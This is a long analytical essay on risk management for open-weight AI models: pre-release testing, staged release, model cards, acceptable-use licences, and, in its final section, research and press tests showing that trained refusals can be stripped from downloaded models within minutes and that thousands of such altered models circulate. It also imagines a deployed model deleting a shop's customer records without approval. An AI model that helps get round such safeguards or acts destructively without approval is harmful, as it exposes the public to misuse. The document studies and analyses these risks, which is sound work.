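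For open weights, this puts most of the developer's duties before release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai go further in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. An open developer can't rely on filters and account bans to stop some misuse, so it needs a wider margin of safety. Amodei, by contrast, wants testing to show whether open models carry extra risk.

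Dividing duties among several parties can also leave some duties undone. The non-profit Partnership on AI warns of this in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop it held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024. The paper lists 15 measures and names who should take the lead on each.

### What the developer should do before release

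The earliest duty concerns the training data. A developer can leave out dangerous material, such as texts on biological weapons, so that the model never learns it. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rates this as one of the two most important measures, along with an audit in which testers have full access to the model. Both ratings are its researchers' best guesses.

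Filtering suits some subjects better than others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call for research on whether it can limit harmful skills closely tied to useful ones, as attack is to defence in cybersecurity. Filtering must also happen before training, so a company that trains a model for its own service and later decides to publish the weights can't change what the model learned without training it again.

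After training the model, the developer should run a worst-case test, in which it alters the model as an attacker might and measures what the altered version can do. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a crucial step for open releases. Partnership on AI reports a suggestion that open models should be held to a higher standard than proprietary ones. Casper and colleagues reviewed published reports on ten widely downloaded models from 2025 and found such a test described for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

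The result depends on the kind of attacker the developer assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers specify the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they start, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result could decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic. Attackers without expertise matter too. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

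The same paper recounts that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Comparing a model with those already available can also miss a growing danger, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore want developers to review the overall trend periodically as well.

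Almost all these writers recommend staged release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that for some frontier models, only vetted researchers should be able to download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to the framework it co-wrote. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and opened an API, and finally it published the weights. Partnership on AI notes that the weights could leak even when only a small group has early access.

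The remaining duties concern what the developer publishes with the weights:

- **Documents.** Partnership on AI asks for the model's intended uses and limitations, along with advice on building safe products with it.
- **Companion filters.** The UK AI Security Institute considers these useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, even though they are easy to switch off.
- **Provenance marks.** The institute compares these identifying patterns to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful even though people can avoid leaving them.
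- **Reporting channels.** Users need somewhere to report flaws and incidents, and they have to know that it exists.

Partnership on AI also suggests a licence that prohibits harmful uses, but concedes that users may switch to models with fewer restrictions and that this could reduce investment in the safest models.

### An example: releasing a coding model

A laboratory with 80 staff might train a capable coding model and want to publish the weights. A model that is good at finding bugs may also be good at finding ways into other people's computers, so the laboratory needs to know how its model compares with what attackers can already download.

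The UK AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Newer open models have appeared since, so the laboratory would have to run its own comparison. If its model does no better than those newer models, even after being trained for attacks, releasing it adds little risk. If it does much better, publishing the weights immediately would give defenders less time to prepare, and the laboratory should let security companies use the model first.

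The laboratory should retest the model if it changes it late in the process, for example by teaching it to use new tools. Under Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework, Mistral's extra training of Large 4 after the preview might well have called for new tests.

Its model card might say that the model is not intended to change live databases without a person's approval, and list the programming languages in which the model often writes insecure code. The duties would then divide roughly as follows.

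| Who | What they control | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Training, testing and the decision to release | Run worst-case tests, release in stages, publish the card and a filter, sign the files and take reports of flaws |
| Hosting platform | What it hosts and displays | Show where each version came from, check files for malicious code and remove versions built for attacks |
| Modifier | Changes to the weights | Repeat the safety tests, describe the changes and try to preserve the safeguards |
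| Deployer | The model's data, tools and permissions | Limit what the model can reach, require approval for risky actions, keep logs and make mistakes reversible |
| User | Their own requests | Answer for deliberate misuse |

Suppose a shop connects the model to its customer database, and the model deletes the records. The shop is mainly responsible, because it let the model delete data without approval and kept no backup. The laboratory would share the blame if it had seen the model do this in tests and left it out of the model card. A modifier would also share the blame if its fine-tuning had made the model more reckless and it had passed the model on without testing it.

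The laboratory could then follow Drupal's example by publishing a corrected version and an advisory, and the platform could stop offering the old one.

The division helps much less against a criminal who downloads the model to break into a company. Protection then depends almost entirely on the victim's own defences and what the developer did before release. Partnership on AI adds that deliberate misuse may call for public measures, such as security protocols in biological laboratories.

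### Whether small developers can afford this

One objection is that these duties would be too expensive for small companies or volunteer groups. Partnership on AI acknowledges that safety testing takes a lot of resources. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that controlled access requires continuing investment in monitoring and infrastructure. Buytaert shares the worry that costly rules would protect the largest laboratories from competition.

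Supporters of this view would therefore make the duties depend on the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones. Models well below that level would need only simplified tests and community self-governance. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI first published in October 2023, also varies its advice with the type of model and release. For a narrow open model, such as one that generates music, it suggests light monitoring of public feedback.

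Some of the duties also take fairly little work or computing power. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) publishes its model's known limitations and an acceptable-use policy, which people must accept before they download the weights. It also voluntarily publishes documents under the EU's code of practice for AI models. Apertus is not a volunteer project, but a small team could also write a list of limitations and require people to accept a policy before downloading. Casper and colleagues cite a method for filtering training data that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

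Many small developers never train a model from scratch. A volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's model would have a modifier's duties, which are to check whether the safeguards still work and to say what has changed.

The 80-person laboratory's model may be too capable for simplified tests. The laboratory can't try every possible alteration, which Casper and colleagues note would be prohibitively expensive even for large developers. Shared testing tools exist but cover only some kinds of tampering. A government institute could test the model, as the UK's already does with some open models after release. If nobody can test a model that may be dangerous, the laboratory's limited budget is a reason to delay publishing the weights, since the public would bear the risk.

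### When a staged release should stop

A staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can prevent the next. In its guidance from the 2024 workshop, Partnership on AI admitted that nobody had yet set out the levels of risk that would weigh against open release. In June 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* still found no clear mechanism for deciding when to withhold a model's weights.

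Without a stopping point, a preview may do little more than delay the release. Promising to release the weights when the preview opens, as Mistral did with Large 4, makes it harder for a company to change its mind if testers find something alarming.

*Beyond the Binary* takes a firm position that developers must not release a model at all if they can't do so safely. It leaves government AI safety institutes to work out the thresholds. Concordia AI and Z.ai offer a more detailed answer by sorting models into three zones:

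- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone alters the model for harm.
- In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

This gives staged release a stopping point, though an imprecise one, because the boundaries rest on an overall judgement that includes how well society could withstand the harm. The framework is also voluntary, and a developer eager to publish could persuade itself that a red model is yellow.

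Buytaert sets a much higher bar for stopping a release. He thinks a government should block a model only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would.

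*Beyond the Binary* calls for credible evidence that the risks are manageable before a developer publishes the weights, whereas Buytaert wants clear evidence of danger before a government blocks their release. When tests are inconclusive, the weights stay private under the first rule but can be released under the second. Tests will often be inconclusive if Krueger is right about what they can show.

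The two rules are compatible if they apply to different people. A government that bans publication uses force against someone else, so it should need strong evidence. A laboratory deciding about its own model can hold itself to a stricter standard. Before any outsider tries its coding model, the 80-person laboratory could announce that it will keep the weights private if an altered version can carry out serious attacks that are beyond every downloadable model. It could also say when it would reconsider, for instance after software companies have had six months to fix the flaws the model found. Outsiders could then check whether it kept its word.

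## What open developers document now, and whether stated uses bind anyone

Outsiders can hold a developer to its stated commitments only if it publishes enough about its model. Developers differ widely in how much they publish, and some of this variation comes from the habits of particular companies rather than from whether their models are open. Comparing an open model with a hosted one from the same company helps separate the two.

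### Meta's open and hosted models

In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model for agents and coding that can run on a powerful home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate Muse Spark, a larger model that Meta offered only as a hosted service at the time.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for compressed versions of the model, has all three parts of an intended-use statement: intended uses, out-of-scope uses and known weaknesses. The six intended uses are running agents on a user's own device, writing and fixing code, operating other software, interpreting images and documents, generating training data, and grading other models' answers. The out-of-scope uses are audio, anything illegal and anything the licence prohibits. The known weaknesses include errors in long tasks that differ from the training data, and languages Meta has not tested.

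The list of unsuitable uses is the weakest part of the model card. Breaking the law is an unsuitable use of any model, and Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard software licence that doesn't forbid particular purposes. The card doesn't address whether people should use Glimmer to answer medical questions or screen job applicants.

Meta is more forthcoming about test results, including some unfavorable ones. In a test of attacks on agents, 28.4% of attacks on Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. In a test of how models handle personal information, Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, more than twice Gemma's 12.1%.

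The card has a separate section on severe risks. Glimmer falls outside Meta's framework for frontier models because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but Meta rated it anyway and put it at "moderate or lower" risk in three areas. Meta based only the rating for chemical and biological weapons on tests of Glimmer. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those it had given the first version of Muse Spark. A weaker model should usually be less dangerous, but the inference depends on the original ratings being accurate, and Meta doesn't state in the card whether it counted safeguards that work only on a hosted service when it made those ratings.

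On biology and chemistry, Meta compares Glimmer with other models that people can already download. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored higher on all six tests, including a virology test where it scored 48.0% to Glimmer's 37.0%. Meta concludes that releasing Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats. This argument from marginal risk is fairly good, but the card doesn't report a worst-case test. The scores are for Glimmer as released, although Meta also published full-precision weights so that people could train the model further.

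According to the card, Meta tested Glimmer for common uses such as chatbots together with filters on requests and answers. The release files the card lists include the weights and software aids for speed and images, but no filter. Anyone who downloads Glimmer therefore has to add filters before they can infer much about their own system from those results. Meta recommends adding them and advises deployers to treat the model as one part of a system with its own guardrails.

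Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) rates the hosted model's risk before and after safeguards. Before mitigation, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold in some areas. Meta then added several layers of protection, judged that they had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model on that basis. Readers of an open model's card need both ratings even more, because someone who modifies the model can raise its risk back towards the level before mitigation.

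A larger release followed on 15 October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as built for coding and agents. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that had reached the high-risk threshold. Meta gave it extra safety training to prepare it for use outside the controls on Meta's own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), an Arabic news report drawing on the technology site SiliconANGLE. Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models as hosted services.

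If version 1.2 is about as capable as 1.1 in the areas that worried Meta, the extra training has to replace whichever layers stayed on Meta's servers. Its effects also have to last when users train the model further. Meta clearly expects users to do this, since PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for two kinds of further training on the day of release.

Meta has changed what it documents while continuing to release open models, so an open developer can evidently publish a safety assessment when it chooses to. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* criticised Meta for publishing its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A year later, Meta published such an assessment for Glimmer, although the framework did not cover it.

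### Other developers' reports

OpenAI and Google offer both open and hosted models. Casper and colleagues note that both companies combine safety training, filters and enforcement of usage policies for their hosted models. The two companies' reports on their open models have much less in common.

Casper and colleagues reviewed ten widely downloaded models. Among organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they took those with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose each one's most downloaded model as of October. They then checked the accompanying reports for five safety measures: choosing training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing altered versions, releasing in stages, and tracing copies. They recorded how much space the reports gave each measure, without judging whether it worked.

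| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tests of altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
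| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned the other three measures. Google, which has the resources to write as much as OpenAI did, wrote a few sentences about Gemma 3's training data and nothing about the rest. IBM, which is much less prominent in frontier AI, wrote the most about its data. Money and openness therefore explain only part of the pattern.

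Documentation was also sparse for image and video generators that earlier researchers had linked to deepfakes, which Casper and colleagues examined separately. Only the reports for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only in a few sentences.

Some developers publish companion filters that a deployer can install alongside the model. Alibaba has Qwen3Guard, IBM has Granite Guardian and NVIDIA has NemoGuard.

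These reports date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the companies have since done more. Z.ai, which reported none of the five measures for GLM-4.5, later co-wrote the framework that treats open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability. *Beyond the Binary* found in mid-2025 that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. By October 2026, Mistral was publishing refusal rates for Large 4 and planning to give outside experts a less restricted version.

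Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in a developer's documentation. Meta's card for Glimmer reports biology and chemistry scores for Gemma 4 and Kimi K3, which readers can compare with whatever Google and Kimi's developer publish. Meta had a reason to include these scores, since its argument depends on Glimmer adding little to what stronger models already offer, but anyone with the weights and the test questions can repeat the measurements.

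### How common risk documentation is

The large developers account for very few of the models people share. In *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024) examined 700,072 public repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024. They kept the 456,545 that seemed ready for use, for example because the model card explained how to run the model, and used software to check which sections of each card the developer had filled in.

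Only 2.2% of these models came with documentation of risks or limitations, 15.9% with some reported evaluation of performance, and about 0.7% with both. Individuals had uploaded more than 86% of the models, and only 5.46% were used in an app on the site, so the low figures mostly reflect hobby projects and experiments. Companies, universities and non-profits documented risks more often than average.

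A further 19% or so of the models had a heading for risks with nothing useful beneath it. Some software tools automatically create a card from Hugging Face's template, with a placeholder asking for more information, and many developers leave it unchanged. Before Chakraborti and colleagues removed these cases, 21.6% of models appeared to have a risk section. Developers could therefore easily satisfy a rule that required only a heading without providing any useful information about risks.

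The study left out gated repositories, where people must request access or accept terms before they can see the files, so it may have missed the developers who make the most effort to get users to agree to a policy. The software looked for text in the card, so it would also have missed a developer who discussed risks only in a separate technical paper.

Chakraborti and colleagues next examined which developers write about risks, using the 7,093 models with known sizes and published training data (the abstract gives 7,903, apparently with two digits swapped). Of these, 7.86% documented risks. In a regression that held constant factors such as a model's size, age, popularity and subject area, models whose developers reported an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of having a risk section.

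That makes sense if testing a model teaches its developer where it fails, although conscientious developers may be more likely both to test their models and to document the risks. Developers of medical and financial models were no more likely than others to document risks, which is worrying because mistakes in those fields can be expensive or dangerous.

Models that scored higher on public tests, by contrast, were less likely to have documented risks. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 789 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking based on six popular tests of language models. The odds that a developer had documented risks were 53.4% lower for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. For example, if a model had a 10% chance of having a risk section, one that scored a standard deviation higher would have about a 5% chance. Companies on the leaderboard were less likely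 than other participants to document risks, although companies across all of Hugging Face did so more often than average.

A high ranking may persuade developers that their models work well in general, so they see less need to look for weaknesses. Some developers may also care about little besides the ranking. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and a leaderboard that closed in June 2024 may not reflect how frontier laboratories behave now. Still, the study weakens the assumption that the most capable models will come with the best warnings.

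### Why developers leave things out

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers in the US and Europe who had documented generative models on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Most had fine-tuned other people's models, and two had worked on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Each interview lasted about an hour.

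Most of the developers saw a model card as a way to help people run the model. One compared his card to the instructions he would publish with ordinary code. Some also used the card to promote the model against its competitors, and some used it to think through ethical questions. These purposes can conflict, because a developer who wants more users has little reason to put the model's worst failures near the top of the page.

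The developers were unsure what to include, how to report it and whose job it was. Generative models make all three questions harder. The developer of a spam filter can test it on spam, but someone who fine-tunes a chatbot has to decide which of its many possible uses to test and describe. If the chatbot started from another company's weights, it is also unclear whether the person fine-tuning it should describe the original model's weaknesses or only their own changes.

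Tang and colleagues interviewed thirteen people, too few to show how common these problems are. They recruited only people who had documented a model, so the study leaves out developers who publish without a model card. They cite earlier research in which developers at companies also struggled to decide what their documents should cover, who would read them and how much detail to give.

Open platforms lack some of the support a large company can provide, such as a safety team to run tests and lawyers to check wording. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend better shared evaluation tools and clearer roles, which seems more promising than asking volunteers to write more documentation.

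### What a stated use tells a deployer

A travel agency might want to run Glimmer on its own computers to read customers' emails and issue refunds. Meta's card says that the model suits this kind of work, that more than a quarter of attacks on agents succeeded in one test, and that a person should confirm actions that can't be undone. The agency could reasonably have an employee approve every refund.

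The card is less helpful if the customers write in Finnish. Meta trained Glimmer on data in more than 100 languages but hasn't evaluated it in all of them, and warns that it may perform worse outside a "strongly supported set". The card doesn't list the languages in that set, so the agency would have to run its own tests in Finnish.

An intended-use statement is most useful to a deployer when it lists specific failures and ways to respond to them. General warnings, such as Meta's statement that Glimmer may produce inaccurate or biased answers, apply to every current language model and give the deployer nothing to act on.

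The agency should also write a narrower statement of its own. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) made this point about the guide Meta published with Llama 2, which left a great deal to deployers but spent only one paragraph on defining what their products were for. The paper argued that a clear, narrow use may be one of the best protections available. Its example was a chatbot for comparing colleges, which can decline any question that isn't about colleges, so its makers don't have to anticipate every dangerous question on other subjects. Meta can't restrict Glimmer this way without making it useless to most people, but a travel agency loses nothing if its refund assistant declines questions about chemistry.

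Information about a model's intended uses and risks must first reach the deployer. When NVIDIA offers Glimmer on its own site, it restates the intended uses and links to Meta's model card. Many developers who modify models provide less information, judging by how few models on Hugging Face have a risk section.

People may also discover a model's weaknesses after its release. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees used his model card to announce a bug, but a deployer who downloaded the model months earlier may never open the card again.

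### Who takes the blame

A stated use can also affect who is to blame when something goes wrong. Meta writes in Glimmer's card that the model isn't intended for people under 18, and that deployers who put it in a system that children may use are responsible for assessing and reducing the risks and for complying with the law.

Whether such a clause is legally binding depends on the country and the licence, and Meta can't settle the matter by writing this down. But the statement creates a record of what the deployer knew. If the travel agency let Glimmer issue refunds without approval and a fraudster emptied its account, the agency couldn't claim nobody had warned it.

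Developers have a reason to be specific about intended uses, but they are also tempted to disclaim everything. A model card can list many uses to attract people, then warn that the model may fail at any of them. A warning that covers every possible failure gives deployers so little guidance that it shouldn't count for much in deciding who was at fault.

Hosted models need such statements for the same reasons. A travel agency that uses a model through an API still chooses what the model can do with customers' money. But the commercial provider has a contract with the agency and may have logs of what happened, while an open developer often has only the model card.

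### Llama and the ban on military use

For its Llama models, Meta has tried to restrict users as well as inform them by listing forbidden uses in an acceptable-use policy. Under the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to use the model for illegal purposes such as violence, terrorism or the exploitation of children, and not to let others do so. Meta kept almost the same opening in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Under the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the terms without having to sign anything.

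The terms are meant to follow the model from one person to another. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers copying, distributing and modifying the model as well as using it. Some people who modify a model pass such terms on. A Hugging Face user called frankaging published an altered Llama 2 with a *Llama 2 and ReFT Model Acceptable Use Policy* copied from Meta's. The title is new, but the text is still written in Meta's name and refers readers to Meta's website for the latest version.

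Meta also forbade military use, but the Chinese military allegedly ignored the ban. *Beyond the Binary* concludes from this that regulators should worry more about who can obtain a model's weights than about its licence terms.

To enforce the ban, Meta would have to learn about the project, show that the model came from Llama and find someone a court could order to stop. A military laboratory can keep its work secret, and an American court has little power over a laboratory in China.

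The ban may have deterred some users despite the one alleged breach, because a defence contractor that chose a different model after its lawyers read the licence would never appear in the news. The ban probably affects organisations with something to lose in court, though these are seldom the ones people fear most.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also invites researchers, government agencies and their partners to contact the company about a possible exception if the policy forbids what they want to do. For organisations willing to identify themselves, the ban therefore works more like a permission system, and Meta can choose which governments to help. But a foreign military that expects a refusal can download the model without asking.

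Bans on certain uses can hinder safety work. Casper and colleagues complain that some major open-weight developers use legal language or technical obstacles that impede people who test models in good faith. A criminal will ignore a clause against producing harmful content, but a university's lawyers may tell a researcher to obey it. Developers can reduce this problem by promising not to take legal action against good-faith testers, known as a "safe harbour", but not all of them do so consistently.

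### Enforcing a licence

Technology may eventually make licence breaches easier to detect. Researchers can already compare two sets of weights to estimate whether one came from the other, which Casper and colleagues suggest could help developers enforce their licences. Checking every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods are less reliable when someone has merged several models or disguised a model's origin. They also work best on published models, so they are more likely to detect a breach by a careless start-up than one by a secret military project.

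Meta can do more to enforce its rules when it runs the service itself. Its acceptable-use policy for developers who build software for its AI glasses begins in nearly the same words as the Llama policies, and it allows Meta to disable the accounts of developers who break the rules (Meta, 2026).

Licences are easier to enforce against companies that sell access to a model, because those companies have to advertise. Meta relies on this in its licence for Muse Spark Open. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, any business with more than $20 million in revenue over the past year must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before offering the model through an API. Individuals, researchers and small start-ups can use it without paying. Meta can look for violators by checking which large companies list the model in their catalogues.

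Other developers restrict much less, and Meta itself uses different licences for different models.

| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Meta's own | Users accept a list of forbidden purposes |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No forbidden purposes in the licence itself |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Larger businesses need an agreement to sell access |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own | Anyone offering the model as a service needs a commercial licence |
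| DeepSeek's open models | MIT or similar | No revenue limit on selling access |

Many developers welcome permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which they already know from ordinary software. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called Glimmer's licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". With a permissive licence, a deployer doesn't need a lawyer to work out whether an unusual clause covers its product, and developers who modify models can combine several under such licences without checking whether their terms conflict.

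A developer that drops its list of forbidden purposes loses little protection against criminals, who could ignore the list anyway. It does give up a possible legal claim against an identifiable company that uses the model for something harmful but lawful, such as some kinds of surveillance. How serious that loss is depends on whether the developer would ever have sued. Under a permissive licence, the developer can still publish a statement of intended uses as information. Glimmer's card still links to a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 already allows use for any purpose, so the policy probably does not bind someone who never agreed to it.

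Companies that host open models can restore some of these limits for their own customers. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that several API providers offer Muse Spark Open, and each can set terms and close accounts as any commercial provider would. Glimmer's terms depend on where people get the model. Anyone who tries it on NVIDIA's site must follow NVIDIA's terms of service and model agreement, while someone who downloads it from Hugging Face receives it under Apache 2.0.

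## Whether ordinary guardrails survive release

A trained refusal comes with the weights and affects everyone who runs the model as released, whereas a licence works only on people who worry about breaking it. How well the refusal survives release depends on what refusal training changes inside the model, and research suggests that it changes rather little.

### Why trained refusals are fragile

A language model picks up most of its knowledge early in training, from an enormous amount of text that includes chemistry, medicine and computer security. Refusal training comes later and leaves in place most of the knowledge the model would use to answer harmful requests.

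*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal as a kind of routing. Partway through its computation, the model already has an internal signal that a request is harmful, and refusal training links that signal to a refusal. The researchers took a model whose refusals had weakened after further training and measured, layer by layer, how strongly it tended towards refusing or complying. The tendency to refuse was still there, but the tendency to comply had grown and was the stronger of the two by the end of the computation.

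The link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it is easy to disturb. Guo and colleagues found that the model's refusals depended on a narrower set of patterns in the weights than its answers to science questions did, so a small change could break the refusals while damaging the science answers much less. A few examples of safe behaviour were then enough to restore the refusals, which suggests that the model had never lost its ability to recognise a harmful request.

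Filters are even easier to get rid of, since anyone who has the weights can simply run the model without them.

### Measuring what refusals hide

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, have proposed a way to measure how much a model's guardrails are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, start from two figures: the share of questions on hazardous subjects that a model answers correctly, and the share of harmful requests it complies with. They multiply the two to get what they call the model's effective dangerous capabilities:

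**effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy × compliance**

The safety gap is this score after someone has removed the refusals, minus the score before.

As a made-up example, suppose a model answers 80% of the hazardous questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests. Its score is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone removes its refusals and it then complies with 90% of the requests, its score rises to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The safety gap is the difference, 0.68. A model that answers only 50% of the questions correctly, with the same compliance rates, would go from 0.025 to 0.45. Its gap is smaller, about 0.43, because it has less hazardous knowledge to expose when its refusals are removed.

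Dombrowski and colleagues tested knowledge with a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but a model that does well probably also knows a good deal about the dangerous parts of the subject. To test compliance, the researchers used one AI model to generate requests for help with attacks and another to judge the answers.

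The table gives the researchers' biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models, with sizes in billions of weights. They tried two ways of removing refusals, and the table uses the one they managed to apply at every size. The scores and gaps come from multiplying their published percentages.

| Model size | Accuracy before and after | Compliance before and after | Score before and after | Safety gap |
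|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals mostly changed whether the models answered and had little effect on the models' knowledge. With refusals intact, the largest model scores about the same as one with 3 billion weights, so a developer that tested only the finished product could easily conclude that the larger model was no more dangerous. Without refusals, the score rises with each increase in model size.

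Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This is broadly right, but the gap dips at 70 billion weights because the model of that size, Llama 3.3, already complied with 18% of the requests as released. The older Llama 3.1 of the same size complied with 39%, and its gap was only 0.34.

A small gap can therefore mean that a model had weak guardrails to begin with. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models complied with 74% of the biology requests as released. After the researchers tried to remove its refusals, it complied with 51% and showed slightly less knowledge, which makes its safety gap negative. The score after removal is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to release a model's weights.

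The measure has weaknesses. A model with no relevant knowledge would still get about 25% right on a four-option test by guessing. The two figures also come from different sets of questions. A model that can pick the right option may be unable to write instructions that work, so the score may overstate the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only two families of models, both from 2024, with ordinary safety training and no safeguards designed to resist tampering.

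Removing refusals can also damage a model, but developers can't rely on that. On harmless trivia questions, the method behind the table usually lowered the quality of answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the largest Llama model lost only 5. The other method did almost no damage.

These results help interpret the figures that developers publish. Mistral's reported 96.6% refusal rate for Large 4 on malicious cyber requests measures compliance, which can change completely after release. Meta's biology and chemistry scores for Muse Glimmer measure knowledge, which barely changes when refusals are removed. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to the knowledge a copy without refusals would have, but they don't measure what further training for harm could add.

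### How little effort removal takes

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that before 2025, one team removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. But doing so required knowing how to train models.

In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without any specialist hardware. The altered model then discussed subjects the original had refused, including the lethal dose of a poison, according to the newspaper's report, carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. In tests the Financial Times ran with Alice, a company that checks AI models for their developers, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about attacking a crowd with a toxic gas, generated code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing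 child sexual abuse.

The tests are good evidence that removing the guardrails is quick and cheap. They are weaker evidence of how much the altered models would help an attacker, because a model can answer a question badly, and the lethal dose of a well-known poison is the sort of fact found in textbooks. The stories about child abuse, however, are harmful in themselves, regardless of their accuracy.

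Alice sells security services, so it has something to gain from alarming results, but the companies concerned didn't dispute these. Google called this kind of removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said it assesses models' capabilities first and doesn't release any that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient mitigation. Google and the person close to Meta both pointed to testing before release, and neither claimed that the refusals would last.

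Removing guardrails from the largest models is an uncertain process and often makes them perform worse, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). Researchers have nevertheless demonstrated it on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in July 2026 that nobody outside the developers could say whether guardrails could be removed from the newest models of this size.

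### Counting altered models

Most people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests don't have to alter one themselves, because others have published thousands. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. A research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security found that models altered this way now outnumber those altered in other ways on the site.

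The number of altered models on Hugging Face grew tenfold during this time, much faster than the site as a whole. The site had about 700,000 public repositories in June 2024 and more than two million models by the following summer.

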